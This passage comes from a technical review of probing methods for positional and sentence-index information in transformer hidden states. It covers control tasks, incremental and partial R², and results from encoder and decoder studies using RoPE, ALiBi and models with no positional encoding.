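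- The text-dependent part must not swamp the positional part. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, all drawn at random with the same spread in 720 dimensions. For 512 positions, the best linear probe then has an expected R² of about 0.48. This holds for true position and for random numbers alike, so selectivity is zero.
- The test documents must use the same positions as the training documents. A probe that has learned a separate label for each position has nothing to go on at a new one.

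Two models trained by Lequeu and colleagues could differ widely in selectivity, even though both have an R² of 0.99 for global position in the earliest layer. One adds learned position vectors to the token embeddings. The first two principal components hold only 23.4% of the variance of its 512 position vectors, so the vectors spread over many directions, though they may not be linearly independent. The other model keeps position in a separate stream of 48 numbers per token, and two components hold 94.1% of the variance of its position vectors. A probe on 48 dimensions can account for at most 9% of the variance of 512 random labels, on average, so the separate stream would look highly selective, while the first model might not. Lequeu and colleagues report no control task, so the actual control scores are unknown.

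Low selectivity in a linear position probe suggests that the hidden states work like a lookup table, from which the probe can build almost any function of position. High selectivity, together with a high score on true position, suggests that positions lie in order along a few directions, and only this result supports a claim that the model represents position as a quantity.

### Controls that preserve the effect of position

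Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had to separate a hidden state's position from its ability to produce a right answer. They asked language models to reason step by step, saved the hidden state of each token the model wrote, and copied it into a second run in which the model had to answer at once. Their probe predicted whether the second run would give the right answer. States from early in the reasoning lead to right answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by estimating a state's position and predicting the usual success rate there.

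They therefore trained two control probes. For one, they gave all states at a position the same random label, keeping the overall success rate. For the other, they shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, so every position kept its exact success rate but the labels no longer matched the individual states. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen failed one, for which chance is 0.5. Averaged over 25 reasoning tasks, the results were:

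| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against random labels | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against shuffled labels | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The shuffled labels are the better test for a correlated variable. The control probe trained on them can learn only how success varies with position, which helps it little. The real probe scored higher than the control in all 50 combinations of model and task, though by only 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the real probe's own score was close to chance.

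The random labels also show the limits of the derivation above. The saved reasoning ran to at most 400 tokens, and LLaMA's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, enough to fit a separate label for every position. The control probe still reached only 0.615. Most tasks had 250 questions or fewer, which gives few examples per position, and the text-dependent part of the hidden state may have been large. Mehrafarin and Konstas also reused the penalty they had chosen for the real labels, which may have lowered the control probe's score. A rich positional code can ruin this control, but researchers have to run the control to find out whether it does.

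Shuffling labels among tokens at the same position works as a control for some of the four coordinates. It does nothing for global position, since all tokens at position 200 have the same target. For segment index, it swaps the sentence numbers of tokens at position 200 in different documents. A control probe can then learn the average sentence number at each position, so any advantage of the real probe must come from other information in the hidden states.

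Another option is to exchange whole sequences of targets between documents. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for networks that process strings of symbols, including nested brackets. On the bracket task, guessing from position alone gives an accuracy of 0.2423. The control probes averaged between 0.2415 and 0.2432, and the real probes scored 1.000. Exchanging whole sequences preserves how a target changes from token to token, which matters for a segment index that stays constant for twenty tokens and then rises by one. It too is useless for global position in documents of equal length, because every document has the same sequence of targets.

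The explanation a shuffle can test depends on the group within which targets are shuffled. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which probes for the number of tokens remaining in a model's response, also shuffles targets within each response. Its control probe can learn roughly how long a response is, but not how far through the response a token is.

### Incremental and partial R²

It is often simpler to put the correlated variable into the regression. The researcher first predicts the target from the baseline variable alone, then from the baseline and the hidden states together, and scores both on held-out documents. Two measures compare the scores:

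$$\text{incremental } R^2 = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{base}}, \qquad \text{partial } R^2 = \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{base}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose global position alone predicts the segment index with an R² of 0.90, and adding the hidden states raises this to 0.95. The incremental R² is only 0.05, but the partial R² is 0.50 because the hidden states account for half of the variance that position left unexplained. Partial R² has the same form as error reduction computed with squared errors, but it compares against a baseline instead of a shuffled control. When the baseline R² is near 1, the denominator of partial R² is very small and the value becomes unstable, so it is best to report both incremental and partial R².

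A position-only baseline should be able to fit curves as well as straight lines. Hidden states may encode curved functions of position, and if the target also follows a curve, the probe's gain over a linear baseline will include its fit to that curve. With many documents of equal length, the baseline can be the average target at each position in the training data, which can represent any function of position. Adding the hidden states to this baseline is then equivalent to subtracting the training average at each position from both the targets and the hidden states, and fitting the probe to what remains. The probe's R² on the remainder is the partial R². The ridge penalty should apply only to the hidden states, because penalizing the baseline would weaken it and inflate the gain from adding the hidden states.

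Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for classification in *Conditional probing*. They explain why it is not enough to fit one probe to the hidden states and another to the baseline, then subtract the scores. Suppose a representation encodes part of speech only for words that are ambiguous on their own. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on this representation would score below a probe on plain word vectors, even though the representation contains exactly the information the word vectors lack. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the baseline to both probes. One also gets the hidden state, and the other gets zeros in its place.

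The same problem can arise with position. A late layer might no longer encode global position but still encode where sentences begin. A probe on that layer alone might predict the segment index with an R² of 0.40, against 0.90 for a probe on position alone, so subtracting the baseline would give −0.50. But a probe fitted on both the layer and position could still outperform the baseline.

Conditional probing changes some conclusions drawn from simple subtraction and leaves others unchanged. For part-of-speech tags in ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information beyond the word vectors in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the drop between layers. In RoBERTa, a transformer encoder with twelve layers, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that these layers mostly lose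 what the word vectors already contained, and that information from context survives much deeper. For named entities and sentiment in RoBERTa, the pattern across layers did not change.

Researchers can also add variables in stages. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) predicts a language model's hidden states from readers' brain signals and each word's position. The study compares scores from position alone, position plus the signals for earlier words, and position plus all the signals up to the current word. The differences split the total gain into three parts, and the study subtracts the part due to position and attributes only the rest to the brain signals.

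Such splits depend on the order in which the variables are entered. When the hidden states and the baseline carry the same information, whichever is entered first is credited with all of it. A small increment over position therefore means that the hidden states contain little linear information about the segment index beyond what position supplies, though they may still encode the index. If position and segment index nearly coincide in the chosen documents, the better remedy is to choose documents in which they don't.

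### Surface features and untrained networks

Segment progress may also correlate with properties of the words themselves, because full stops and typical opening words partly indicate how far a token is through its segment. A surface-feature baseline measures how well such cues predict segment progress by fitting the same kind of probe to features that require no language model.

Barenholtz used static word vectors, which are the same in every context. Averages of the vectors for the words in a place's name predicted its coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, against the 0.88 to 0.91 that earlier researchers had reported for Llama-2. Static vectors therefore reached more than half of the Llama-2 score without any processing of context. The remaining gap may not come entirely from context, because static vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places with the same name, matched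 the language model Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. Barenholtz also reduced all representations to 300 dimensions for some comparisons, because R² tends to rise with the number of features and the word vectors had far fewer than the language models.

Static vectors of the current token are a natural baseline for a position probe because they contain no information about where the token is. Adding vectors for neighbouring tokens makes the baseline stronger and tests whether the hidden states contain more information about position than a nearby comma or full stop provides.

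Researchers probe untrained networks to test for signals that come from the architecture, and the result depends on which parts they leave untrained. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's trained word vectors through LSTM layers with random weights. A linear probe on the output tagged 96.3% of words correctly, against 96.6% for the trained second layer, but its selectivity was much lower (20.6 against 31.4). When Li and colleagues reset every weight in GPT-2, including the word vectors, the linear probe's accuracy on real tags fell from 89.56% to 38.84%.

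A linear probe can recover position even from a model whose weights are all random. Randomly initialized position vectors differ from one another, so the probe can detect position after they are added to the token vectors, as in the calculation that gave an R² of 0.48. In a decoder, the causal mask also treats early and late tokens differently before training. The right baseline for a claim that training produced a positional code is therefore an untrained copy of the same architecture, probed on the same documents with a newly chosen regularization penalty.

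Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend that probing studies report control tasks, compare probes with ones fitted to random representations, and repeat the analysis across seeds and data splits. Their survey describes control tasks as random labels that break any genuine relationship between activations and the target. For position probes this is too general, since each way of randomizing breaks some relationships and keeps others:

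| Control or baseline | What it can rule out | Main weakness for position probes |
|---|---|---|
| One random label per word | The probe memorized labels word by word | Control scores also rise when words are easy to identify |
| Targets shuffled across all tokens | The probe has enough dimensions to fit noise | R² is near zero when tokens far outnumber dimensions, and correlated variables go undetected |
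| One random number per position | The probe learned a separate value for each position | A rich positional code can give low selectivity |
| Real targets shuffled within each position | The score comes only from how the target varies with position | No effect when the target is global position |
| Whole target sequences exchanged between documents | The score comes only from the target's typical course through a document | No effect on global position in documents of equal length |
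| Position-only baseline with incremental and partial R² | Global position explains the whole score | The baseline gets all the credit for shared information |
| Static word vectors or other surface features | Word identity and punctuation explain the whole score | Weak features make the hidden states look better than they are |
| Untrained network | The architecture alone produces the signal | Correlated variables in the text remain |

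## Global position

Lequeu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on global position, from four small encoders that receive order information in different ways. The evidence on decoders is harder to interpret because the causal mask also provides position information and most researchers measured something other than a ridge R².

### Four encoders trained alike

Each encoder has six layers with six attention heads each, and was trained to fill in masked words on about 22 billion tokens of English web text. One adds a learned position vector to every token embedding, another uses RoPE, and a third uses T5's learned biases for ranges of distance. These three represent each token with 720 numbers. The fourth keeps two vectors per token, one with 720 numbers for meaning and one with 48 for position, and also uses T5's biases. Each of its attention scores is the sum of a term from each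 vector and the bias, and the resulting weights apply to both vectors. The two vectors mix directly only in the feed-forward part, which takes both as input.

During training, a text shorter than 512 tokens starts at a randomly chosen position. Late positions therefore get as much training as early ones, and the model can't associate low positions with the way texts usually begin. The probing documents fill all 512 positions. The scores below are R² on the 100 held-out documents, averaged over five seeds. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 5 is the last.

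| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Relative biases | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Added position vectors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Separate streams, both vectors | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | – |
| Separate streams, meaning vector only | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

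With added position vectors, the typical error grows from about 15 tokens in layer 0 to 63 in layer 4, then doubles to 129 in the last layer. The paper reports the last layer's score as 0.34 in its text but 0.24 in its table. The table is probably right, because the matching score for segment index is 0.23, and segment and position scores stay within 0.06 of each other in every layer of the three ordinary models. The discrepancy matters little, since a score of 0.34 would still mean an error of 120 tokens, compared with 148 for always guessing the middle.

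RoPE's best score is 0.32, which corresponds to an error of 122 tokens. The relative biases do better, with a best score of 0.50 and an error of 105 tokens. Their score jumps between layers 0 and 1, which would fit a signal that starts at the edges of the text and spreads inward. T5 uses the same bias for all distances beyond 128 tokens, so one layer gives a token in the middle of the document only a rough indication of its distance from the edges. In the next layer, that token can attend to tokens whose hidden states already differ because they are near an edge.

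Two models reach an R² of 0.99 in layer 0 but encode position very differently. In the model with a separate position stream, the two main components of the learned vectors are slow waves, with over 98% of their power in the four lowest frequencies. Slow waves suit a linear probe because half a cosine wave spanning the document falls steadily from start to end, and would alone give a linear R² of 0.986. In the model with added position vectors, the main components have less than 0.2% of their power at those frequencies, but a regression with 720 weights can still combine many fast waves into a straight line.

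Despite its low position score, the RoPE model did no worse than the added-vector model on ordinary tasks. The two tied on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests (both averaged 0.79), and the RoPE model scored higher on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage (0.86 against 0.82). These tasks therefore do not require a linear readout of global position.

### The last layer and the word-prediction objective

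All three ordinary models lose position information in the last layer, possibly because of the training task. A prediction head maps the last hidden state linearly to a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a token's index is almost no help in predicting the missing word. Any position information left in the hidden state adds noise to the scores, so training should remove it.

The separate streams allowed Lequeu and colleagues to test this. In the standard version, the head receives only the meaning vector. They trained a second copy, changing only the head's input so that it receives both the meaning and position vectors. The two copies had similar position scores from layer 0 to layer 4. In the last layer, the position vector's score dropped sharply only in the second copy.

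This is good evidence that the objective causes at least part of the loss, because the copies differ only in the prediction head. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because no training signal reaches the last layer's position vector in the standard copy. The residual connection carries that vector up from layer 4, and the last layer's own contribution to it is untrained. The experiment therefore shows that word prediction removes readable position, but not that a last layer trained for another purpose would keep it. It also doesn't explain the earlier decline in the model with added vectors, from 0.97 in layer 2 to 0.82 in layer 4.

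Six layers and 512 tokens are very little by current standards, and Lequeu and colleagues had not checked whether the results hold in models with billions of parameters. The separate-stream model also has about 6% more parameters per token than the other three. Because all four models are encoders, the low scores for RoPE are weak evidence about the decoders that most people use.

### Decoders with no positional encoding

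Haviv and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter decoders on 1,024-token texts. Each decoder used learned position vectors, sinusoidal encodings, ALiBi or no position encoding. The decoder without an encoding reached a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for learned vectors and 12.51 for ALiBi. To test whether the hidden states encoded position, they trained a two-layer ReLU network to predict which of the 1,024 positions each hidden state came from, and measured how far off its predictions were on average.

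In the decoder without a positional encoding, the probe did no better than chance in the first layer. Within four layers it could locate tokens, apparently better than in the ALiBi model, and by the middle of the network it did about as well as with learned position vectors. Its predictions were precise near the start of the text and less precise further in. All four models lost much of this information in the final layers, which resembles what happened in the encoders. Since the probe was nonlinear, that loss can't just be a change from a linear to a curved code.

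Haviv and colleagues also argued that the model needs this information. In a smaller decoder without a positional encoding, they shuffled the words before a randomly chosen token and found that the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. But shuffling also destroys every phrase in the context. The loss would rise just as much in a model that only distinguished recent words from distant ones, even if it never used the index that the probe decodes. The experiment therefore shows that the model is sensitive to word order. Testing whether it uses the index would require changing the positional part of the hidden states while leaving the words in place.

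They conjectured that the position information comes from causal attention, which lets the model count a token's predecessors. In a simple version, the text begins with a special marker, and one head attends equally to every token so far. At the $n$-th token, the head's output contains $1/n$ of the marker's value vector, from which a nonlinear probe can recover $n$ exactly. A linear probe mostly can't, because $1/n$ falls steeply over the first few tokens and is nearly flat afterwards. Over 512 positions, the best straight-line fit from $1/n$ to $n$ has an R² of only 0.09. A ReLU probe's success therefore doesn't imply that ridge regression will reach a high R², although the model's own feed-forward layers could convert $1/n$ into something closer to linear in $n$.

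### Position in an untrained decoder

A decoder's hidden states can carry positional information even without training. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, froze a decoder with random weights and no positional encoding. They fed it random vectors instead of words, so the inputs contained no language or order, and trained a two-layer ReLU probe to predict position from its outputs. Always guessing the middle of a 512-token input gives an average error of 128 tokens. The probe's error was lower than this, and it decreased when the decoder had more layers.

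The explanation is that averages of more things vary less. With small random weights, all attention scores are close to zero, so the softmax spreads attention almost evenly. The token at position $m$, counting from 1, then receives the average of $m$ unrelated value vectors. The variance of such an average is $1/m$ of the variance of a single vector. With hidden states of $d$ numbers and random weights of standard deviation $\sigma$, each number in the attention output $o_m$ has variance

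$$\operatorname{Var}(o_m) = \frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}$$

For $d = 768$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the variance is 0.094 at the first token, 0.0094 at the tenth and 0.00018 at the 512th. Most of the change comes early, which may be why late positions are hard to decode. In an encoder, every token averages over all $L$ tokens, so the variance is $d^2\sigma^4/L$ at every position and can't be used to tell positions apart. Normalization fixes a vector's overall size but doesn't remove the signal completely, because the individual dimensions still vary by amounts that depend on $m$.

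The best possible R² for a linear probe on this attention output is zero, because the output's average over random inputs is zero at every position and linear regression can use only differences in averages. A nonlinear function can turn differences in spread into differences in averages. For example, when normally distributed numbers with mean zero pass through a ReLU, their average becomes 0.4 times their original standard deviation. The ReLU in a nonlinear probe can do this, and so can the decoder's feed-forward layers, which is one way position could become linearly readable in later layers.

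Chi and colleagues trained such a decoder on real text. The variance in its lowest layer still declined nearly as predicted, but the variance in higher layers deviated from the prediction.

In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) think variance alone is too weak a cue and propose similarity between neighbours instead. Tokens 100 and 101, for example, average almost the same vectors. If attention is even and the value vectors are unrelated, the averages at positions $i < j$ have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{i/j}$, which is 0.995 for tokens 100 and 101 but 0.5 for tokens 100 and 400.

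They tested this on small six-layer decoders trained on tasks such as reversing a string of digits, and counted how often the nearer of two earlier tokens was also the more similar one. Before any attention, this happened about half the time, as it would for random vectors. After one causal layer, it happened at least 80% of the time in both trained and untrained models. Ordering tokens by variance worked nearly as well in the untrained models but became erratic after training. On a sorting task, the last-layer score was 0.43 for variance and 0.76 for similarity.

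The probing results of Zuo and colleagues seem to contradict those of Chi and colleagues. A four-layer network given the raw hidden states of untrained decoders predicted position poorly, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that those models have no fixed positional code before training. The results may differ because Zuo and colleagues fitted the probe to strings of the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on strings of 0 to 4, while Chi and colleagues drew all their vectors from one distribution. With only five different digits, the running average soon settles near a point that depends on which digits they are, and what a probe learns about one such point may not transfer to another. In any case, an ordinary position probe can't use the similarity cue, because the cue is a relation between two hidden states and the probe receives only one.

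All of these mechanisms need tokens that differ. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, cite a proof that a decoder's first attention layer can reconstruct positions perfectly without a positional encoding, but they also point out that this must fail if every token in the input is the same. Each weighted average of the tokens' values is then the same vector, so the hidden states are identical at all positions. This is also true with RoPE, because RoPE changes the weights in the average, which don't matter when all the values are equal.

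### Where rotary decoders get absolute position

In a RoPE decoder, both the causal mask and the rotations affect attention. In *Behind RoPE*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) isolated the mask's effect by analysing a decoder with no learned weights, no feed-forward layers and unrelated input vectors. After one layer, a token has the same dot product with every earlier token, but the vectors get shorter along the text, from a length of 2 at the first token towards 1, because later tokens average over more inputs. Normalization then scales the vectors to equal length, which gives nearby earlier tokens higher scores than distant ones. When they added RoPE to this model, the scores no longer depended on distance alone, and they found the same distortion in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B.

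Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace absolute position in RoPE decoders to the softmax and to the first token. Suppose that the raw attention scores, or logits, depend only on distance, as RoPE intends. Write $f(i-j)$ for the logit between tokens $i$ and $j$, counting from 0. The attention weight is then

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}$$

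The numerator depends on distance, but the denominator has $i+1$ terms, so it depends on the token's position. If all logits are equal, the second token in a text gives its predecessor a weight of 1/2, and the hundredth gives its predecessor 1/100. If $e^{f(d)}$ halves with each step of distance, $Z_i$ starts at 1, reaches 1.94 by the fifth token and approaches 2, so position has almost no effect on it after the first few tokens. Without the mask, the sum has the same number of terms for every token, though its value still varies a little near the edges of the text.

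The first token attends only to itself, so its hidden state at every layer depends only on its own embedding. Llama and Mistral models put the same start marker before every text. Ruscio and colleagues found that the marker's hidden state at each layer they measured was identical across eight different prompts. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, its norm is about 593, about 14 times that of a typical later token. Qwen-2.5-3B has no start marker, so the hidden state at its first position changes with the first word of the text.

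Together these give a RoPE decoder a fixed vector at the start of the sequence and attention weights on it that depend on position, which are what the counting mechanism needs.

### Measuring the leak in attention logits

Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position leaks into attention by sampling 4,000 pairs of tokens for each head from 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. Their baseline regression predicts the logit from distance alone, with a separate free value for each distance so that it can fit the sum of cosines that RoPE produces, which a straight line could not. The full regression adds the two positions $i$ and $j$, and the resulting increase in R² is their measure of the leak. Since the baseline already accounts for the difference between the positions, adding both introduces only one extra slope.

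Averaged over heads, the incremental R² for global position was small: 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B. Single heads in Mistral reached 0.24. In Llama-3.2-1B, random tokens gave practically the same average as real text, so the effect doesn't come from the way articles are organized. The effect is concentrated at the start of a passage. The incremental R² was between 0.25 and 0.31 for the first five tokens and below 0.02 beyond the first 25.

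Ruscio and colleagues then removed the causal mask from the trained models and measured again. They attribute the part that disappeared to the mask and the part that survived to position already in the hidden states. The share they assign to the mask depends heavily on how they average:

| Model | All heads together | First five tokens | Average of the layers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 62% | 38% |
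| Qwen-2.5-3B | 91% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 49% | 34% |

Within the Llama family, the mask's share for all heads together was 82% in the 1B model and 64% in both the 3B and 8B models, while the total leak hardly changed.

These figures are inconsistent. The share of the leak that remains across all heads is a weighted average of the shares in the individual layers, so it must lie within their range. But in Llama-3.2-3B, 50% to 70% remains in every layer and only about 35% remains overall. The figures for the other two models are inconsistent in the same way. The two sets of numbers can't come from the same measurements, so the split between the sources is best treated as unknown.

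The split has a deeper problem, because Ruscio and colleagues define the leak on logits, but the denominator $Z_i$ enters only afterwards, in the attention weights. The mask can change a logit only through the hidden states produced by earlier layers. It can't change the first layer's logits at all, so removing it should leave 100% of the leak there, but they report about 50% for Mistral. Using logarithms of the attention weights instead of raw logits would explain this, because those logarithms contain $-\log Z_i$. If the measurements do use raw logits, then the "mask" share in later layers is also positional information carried by the hidden states.

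Their explanation of the differences between models is also doubtful. They suggest that Mistral's sliding window, which limits how far back a token can attend, lets positional information build up across layers. But the original Mistral 7B had a window of 4,096 tokens, which would not restrict attention within a 256-token passage.

The experiments on the start marker are easier to interpret. With the mask removed, replacing the marker's embedding with that of a random word cut the remaining leak at the first five tokens by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. Replacing the marker's hidden state at one middle layer cut the leak by 22%, but replacing it at every layer with an average taken from the same passage raised the leak by 28%. Ruscio and colleagues think the leak rose because the replacement varied between passages, whereas the original was constant.

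In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the hidden-state direction that best predicts position reduced the leak by only 3%, while switching off 52 randomly chosen heads reduced it by 17%. Either attention uses position from many directions at once, or it doesn't rely on the direction that works best for a linear probe. The incremental R² describes logits, so it can't be compared with the encoders' scores. Queries and keys are projections of the hidden state and may drop most of the position it contains.

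### Why RoPE can leave a trace in decoders

Lequeu and colleagues' claim that relative encodings leave no persistent trace is right about RoPE itself in both encoders and decoders, since RoPE leaves the values unchanged. But the two kinds of model average different sets of values. In the middle of a long text, an encoder's token has neighbours on both sides, so moving it by fifty positions hardly changes the average. In a decoder, moving a token fifty positions later adds fifty tokens to the average and changes the weight on the fixed vector at the start, so the hidden state contains position information that doesn't come from RoPE.

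In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) traced how position information develops across layers. They averaged the hidden states at each position over 32,000 texts, so that the effects of individual words cancelled out. They used versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter decoder, that they had trained further with RoPE, ALiBi or no positional encoding. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had distinct averages. By the seventh, the averages were spread out over all 2,048 positions. In a version where each token could attend only to the last 512 tokens, the number of distinct positions grew by 512 with each layer, as expected if position information spreads from the start of the text.

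Dong and colleagues also removed the positional part from selected tokens. In the RoPE model, removing the difference between the averages at the first four positions and the overall average changed the averages at later positions so much that their cosine similarity to the originals was only 0.17. Doing the same to tokens 4 to 256 left a similarity of 0.99. The effect on the model's predictions is harder to interpret. Perplexity rose from 6 to over 1,000 when they altered the first four tokens this way, but only to 12 when they removed the overall average as well. Much of the damage probably comes from a general disruption of attention, since other tokens normally attend heavily to the first ones.

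*Position bias* offers another reason why the start of the text matters so much. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses how strongly each earlier token influences a later one after several layers. Its formula for RoPE includes the number of rightward-only routes from the earlier token to the later one. Early tokens have the most routes, so the bias towards them grows with depth, and RoPE's preference for nearby tokens is too weak to offset it. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that nearby tokens get higher scores, because that finding concerns direct attention within a layer.

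The relative size of the positional part varies a lot between models. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, computed the same kind of averages and divided their magnitude by that of the hidden states, after subtracting the overall mean. On ordinary web text, the ratio was 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.78 for BERT, which both add learned position vectors. It was 0.30 for BLOOM, a decoder with ALiBi, and 0.14 for Llama 2, which uses RoPE. On Wikipedia text, Llama 2's ratio was 0.07.

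A linear probe can read position easily even when the positional part of the hidden state is small, because the probe's R² depends on how much the text changes the hidden state along the directions that carry position. Song and Zhong found that the positional averages are nearly orthogonal to the averages that distinguish documents, though less so in Llama 2 than in GPT-2. None of these decoder studies reports a ridge R² for global position in a RoPE model, so the encoder's 0.32 can't be compared with a decoder score.

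## Sentence and segment index

Lequeu and colleagues define the segment index as a count that starts at 0 and rises by one at every terminal punctuation mark or newline, so most segments are sentences and some are headings or other lines without a full stop. Their probe predicts the index directly, using the same hidden states and documents as the global-position experiment. The index depends only on text up to the current token, so a causal mask doesn't prevent a decoder from computing it.

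Labels of this kind are noisy, since a rule based only on punctuation would start a new segment after the full stop in "Dr. Smith". Newlines are another problem, because the four encoders use BERT's uncased tokenizer, which in its standard form turns newlines into spaces. Lequeu and colleagues mention a newline token as a possible trigger for a segment boundary, so they may have added one to the vocabulary. If they didn't, the probes had to count some boundaries that the models could only infer from the surrounding text.

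### Scores by layer

The R² scores for segment index on the held-out documents were:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added position vectors | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Separate streams, both vectors | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | – |
| Separate streams, position vector only | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 | – |
| Separate streams, meaning vector only | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
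| Relative biases | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| RoPE | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The segment-index scores are nearly the same as the global-position scores. In the model with added position vectors, the R² for segment index is 95% to 96% of the R² for global position in every layer, from layer 0, where position is almost perfectly readable, to the last layer, where the position score has fallen to 0.24. The full separate-stream model has the same ratio throughout.

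A constant ratio is what one would expect if the hidden states contained no information about sentences beyond global position. Write $R^2_{\text{base}}$ for the score that exact global position would get as a predictor of segment index. A hidden state with only a blurred copy of position can predict only the part of the index that follows position, and it recovers that part only as well as it recovers position itself. So

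$$R^2_{\text{segment}} \approx R^2_{\text{position}} \times R^2_{\text{base}}$$

The observed ratio would then equal the baseline, about 0.955. If these models also had a separate sentence counter, its signal would have to weaken in exact proportion to the position signal to keep the ratio unchanged, even through the collapse in the last layer.

The relative-bias model fits this less well, because its ratio is only 87% or 88% in layers 2 to 4. Overfitting may be the reason. Sentence length varies between documents, which affects the segment index but not global position, and a probe fitted on only 400 documents can fit chance correlations between topic and sentence length.

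### What position alone would score

Lequeu and colleagues do not report a position-only baseline in the paper or its appendix, but a reader can roughly estimate its value from a few statistics of the text.

If segment lengths are independent with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a document has passed about $t/\mu$ boundaries by position $t$. After that many segments, the boundary location has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{t/\mu}$ tokens. Dividing by $\mu$ converts this to segments, so the index varies around $t/\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2 t/\mu^3$.

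Documents also differ in style. Let $c$ be the coefficient of variation of segments per token between documents, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This adds a variance of $c^2t^2/\mu^2$. Averaged over all positions from 0 to $N$, the three parts of the index's variance are:

$$\underbrace{\frac{N^2}{12\mu^2}}_{\text{position}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2 N}{2\mu^3}}_{\text{uneven segments}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{c^2N^2}{3\mu^2}}_{\text{differences between documents}}$$

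Position accounts for the first part only. Dividing it by the sum gives

$$R^2_{\text{base}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{6\sigma^2}{N\mu} + 4c^2}$$

For 512-token documents with segments of 20 tokens on average and a standard deviation of 12, the results are:

| $c$ | R² from position alone | Typical error from position alone | Typical error if R² is 0.94 | Partial R² if the full score is 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
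| 0 | 0.92 | 2.1 segments | 1.9 segments | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 2.6 segments | 1.9 segments | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 3.7 segments | 2.0 segments | 0.69 |

If all documents have the same style, an R² of 0.94 is barely better than counting tokens. If they differ moderately, most of what position leaves unexplained is readable from the hidden states, and the model must have some information about where sentences end. The published score is compatible with both. Rounding matters here too, since with $c = 0$ a score anywhere between 0.935 and 0.945 would put partial R² between 0.16 and 0.29. (Strictly, these are minimum values, because the 0.94 comes from hidden states alone, and adding exact position to the regression could raise it a little.)

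In a document of about 26 segments, a probe with an R² of 0.94 is typically off by about two segments. That is accurate enough to distinguish the start of a document from the middle, but often not enough to distinguish a sentence from its neighbour.

Real text violates the derivation's assumptions. Sentence lengths aren't independent, because an article may move from a list of short entries to a passage of long sentences. The count then deviates further from a straight line, which lowers the baseline. The formula also treats the index as continuous, but this matters much less in documents with dozens of segments.

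A baseline of 0.955, which would explain the constant ratio, is possible but fairly high. With 20-token segments and no differences between documents, it requires a standard deviation of 9 tokens or less. Even if every segment within a document had the same length, $c$ would have to be below about 0.11. Joining several texts into one document, as Lequeu and colleagues did, would help by evening out differences in style.

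The baseline has to be measured, which requires only the average segment index at each position in the training documents. Partial R² against this baseline would show how much the hidden states add. It would also be informative for the RoPE and relative-bias encoders. Their best scores, 0.30 and 0.47, are far below any plausible baseline, but their hidden states could still contain some information about sentences that position does not provide.

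Longer inputs make the problem worse if documents are alike in style. With 4,096 tokens and $c = 0$, position alone would score 0.99, because variation in sentence length averages out within each document. Differences between documents do not average out, so choosing more varied documents lowers the baseline. A collection that mixes texts with short and long sentences until $c$ reaches 0.5 would have a baseline of about 0.48 at 512 tokens. Position alone would not easily explain a probe score of 0.94 on such a collection.

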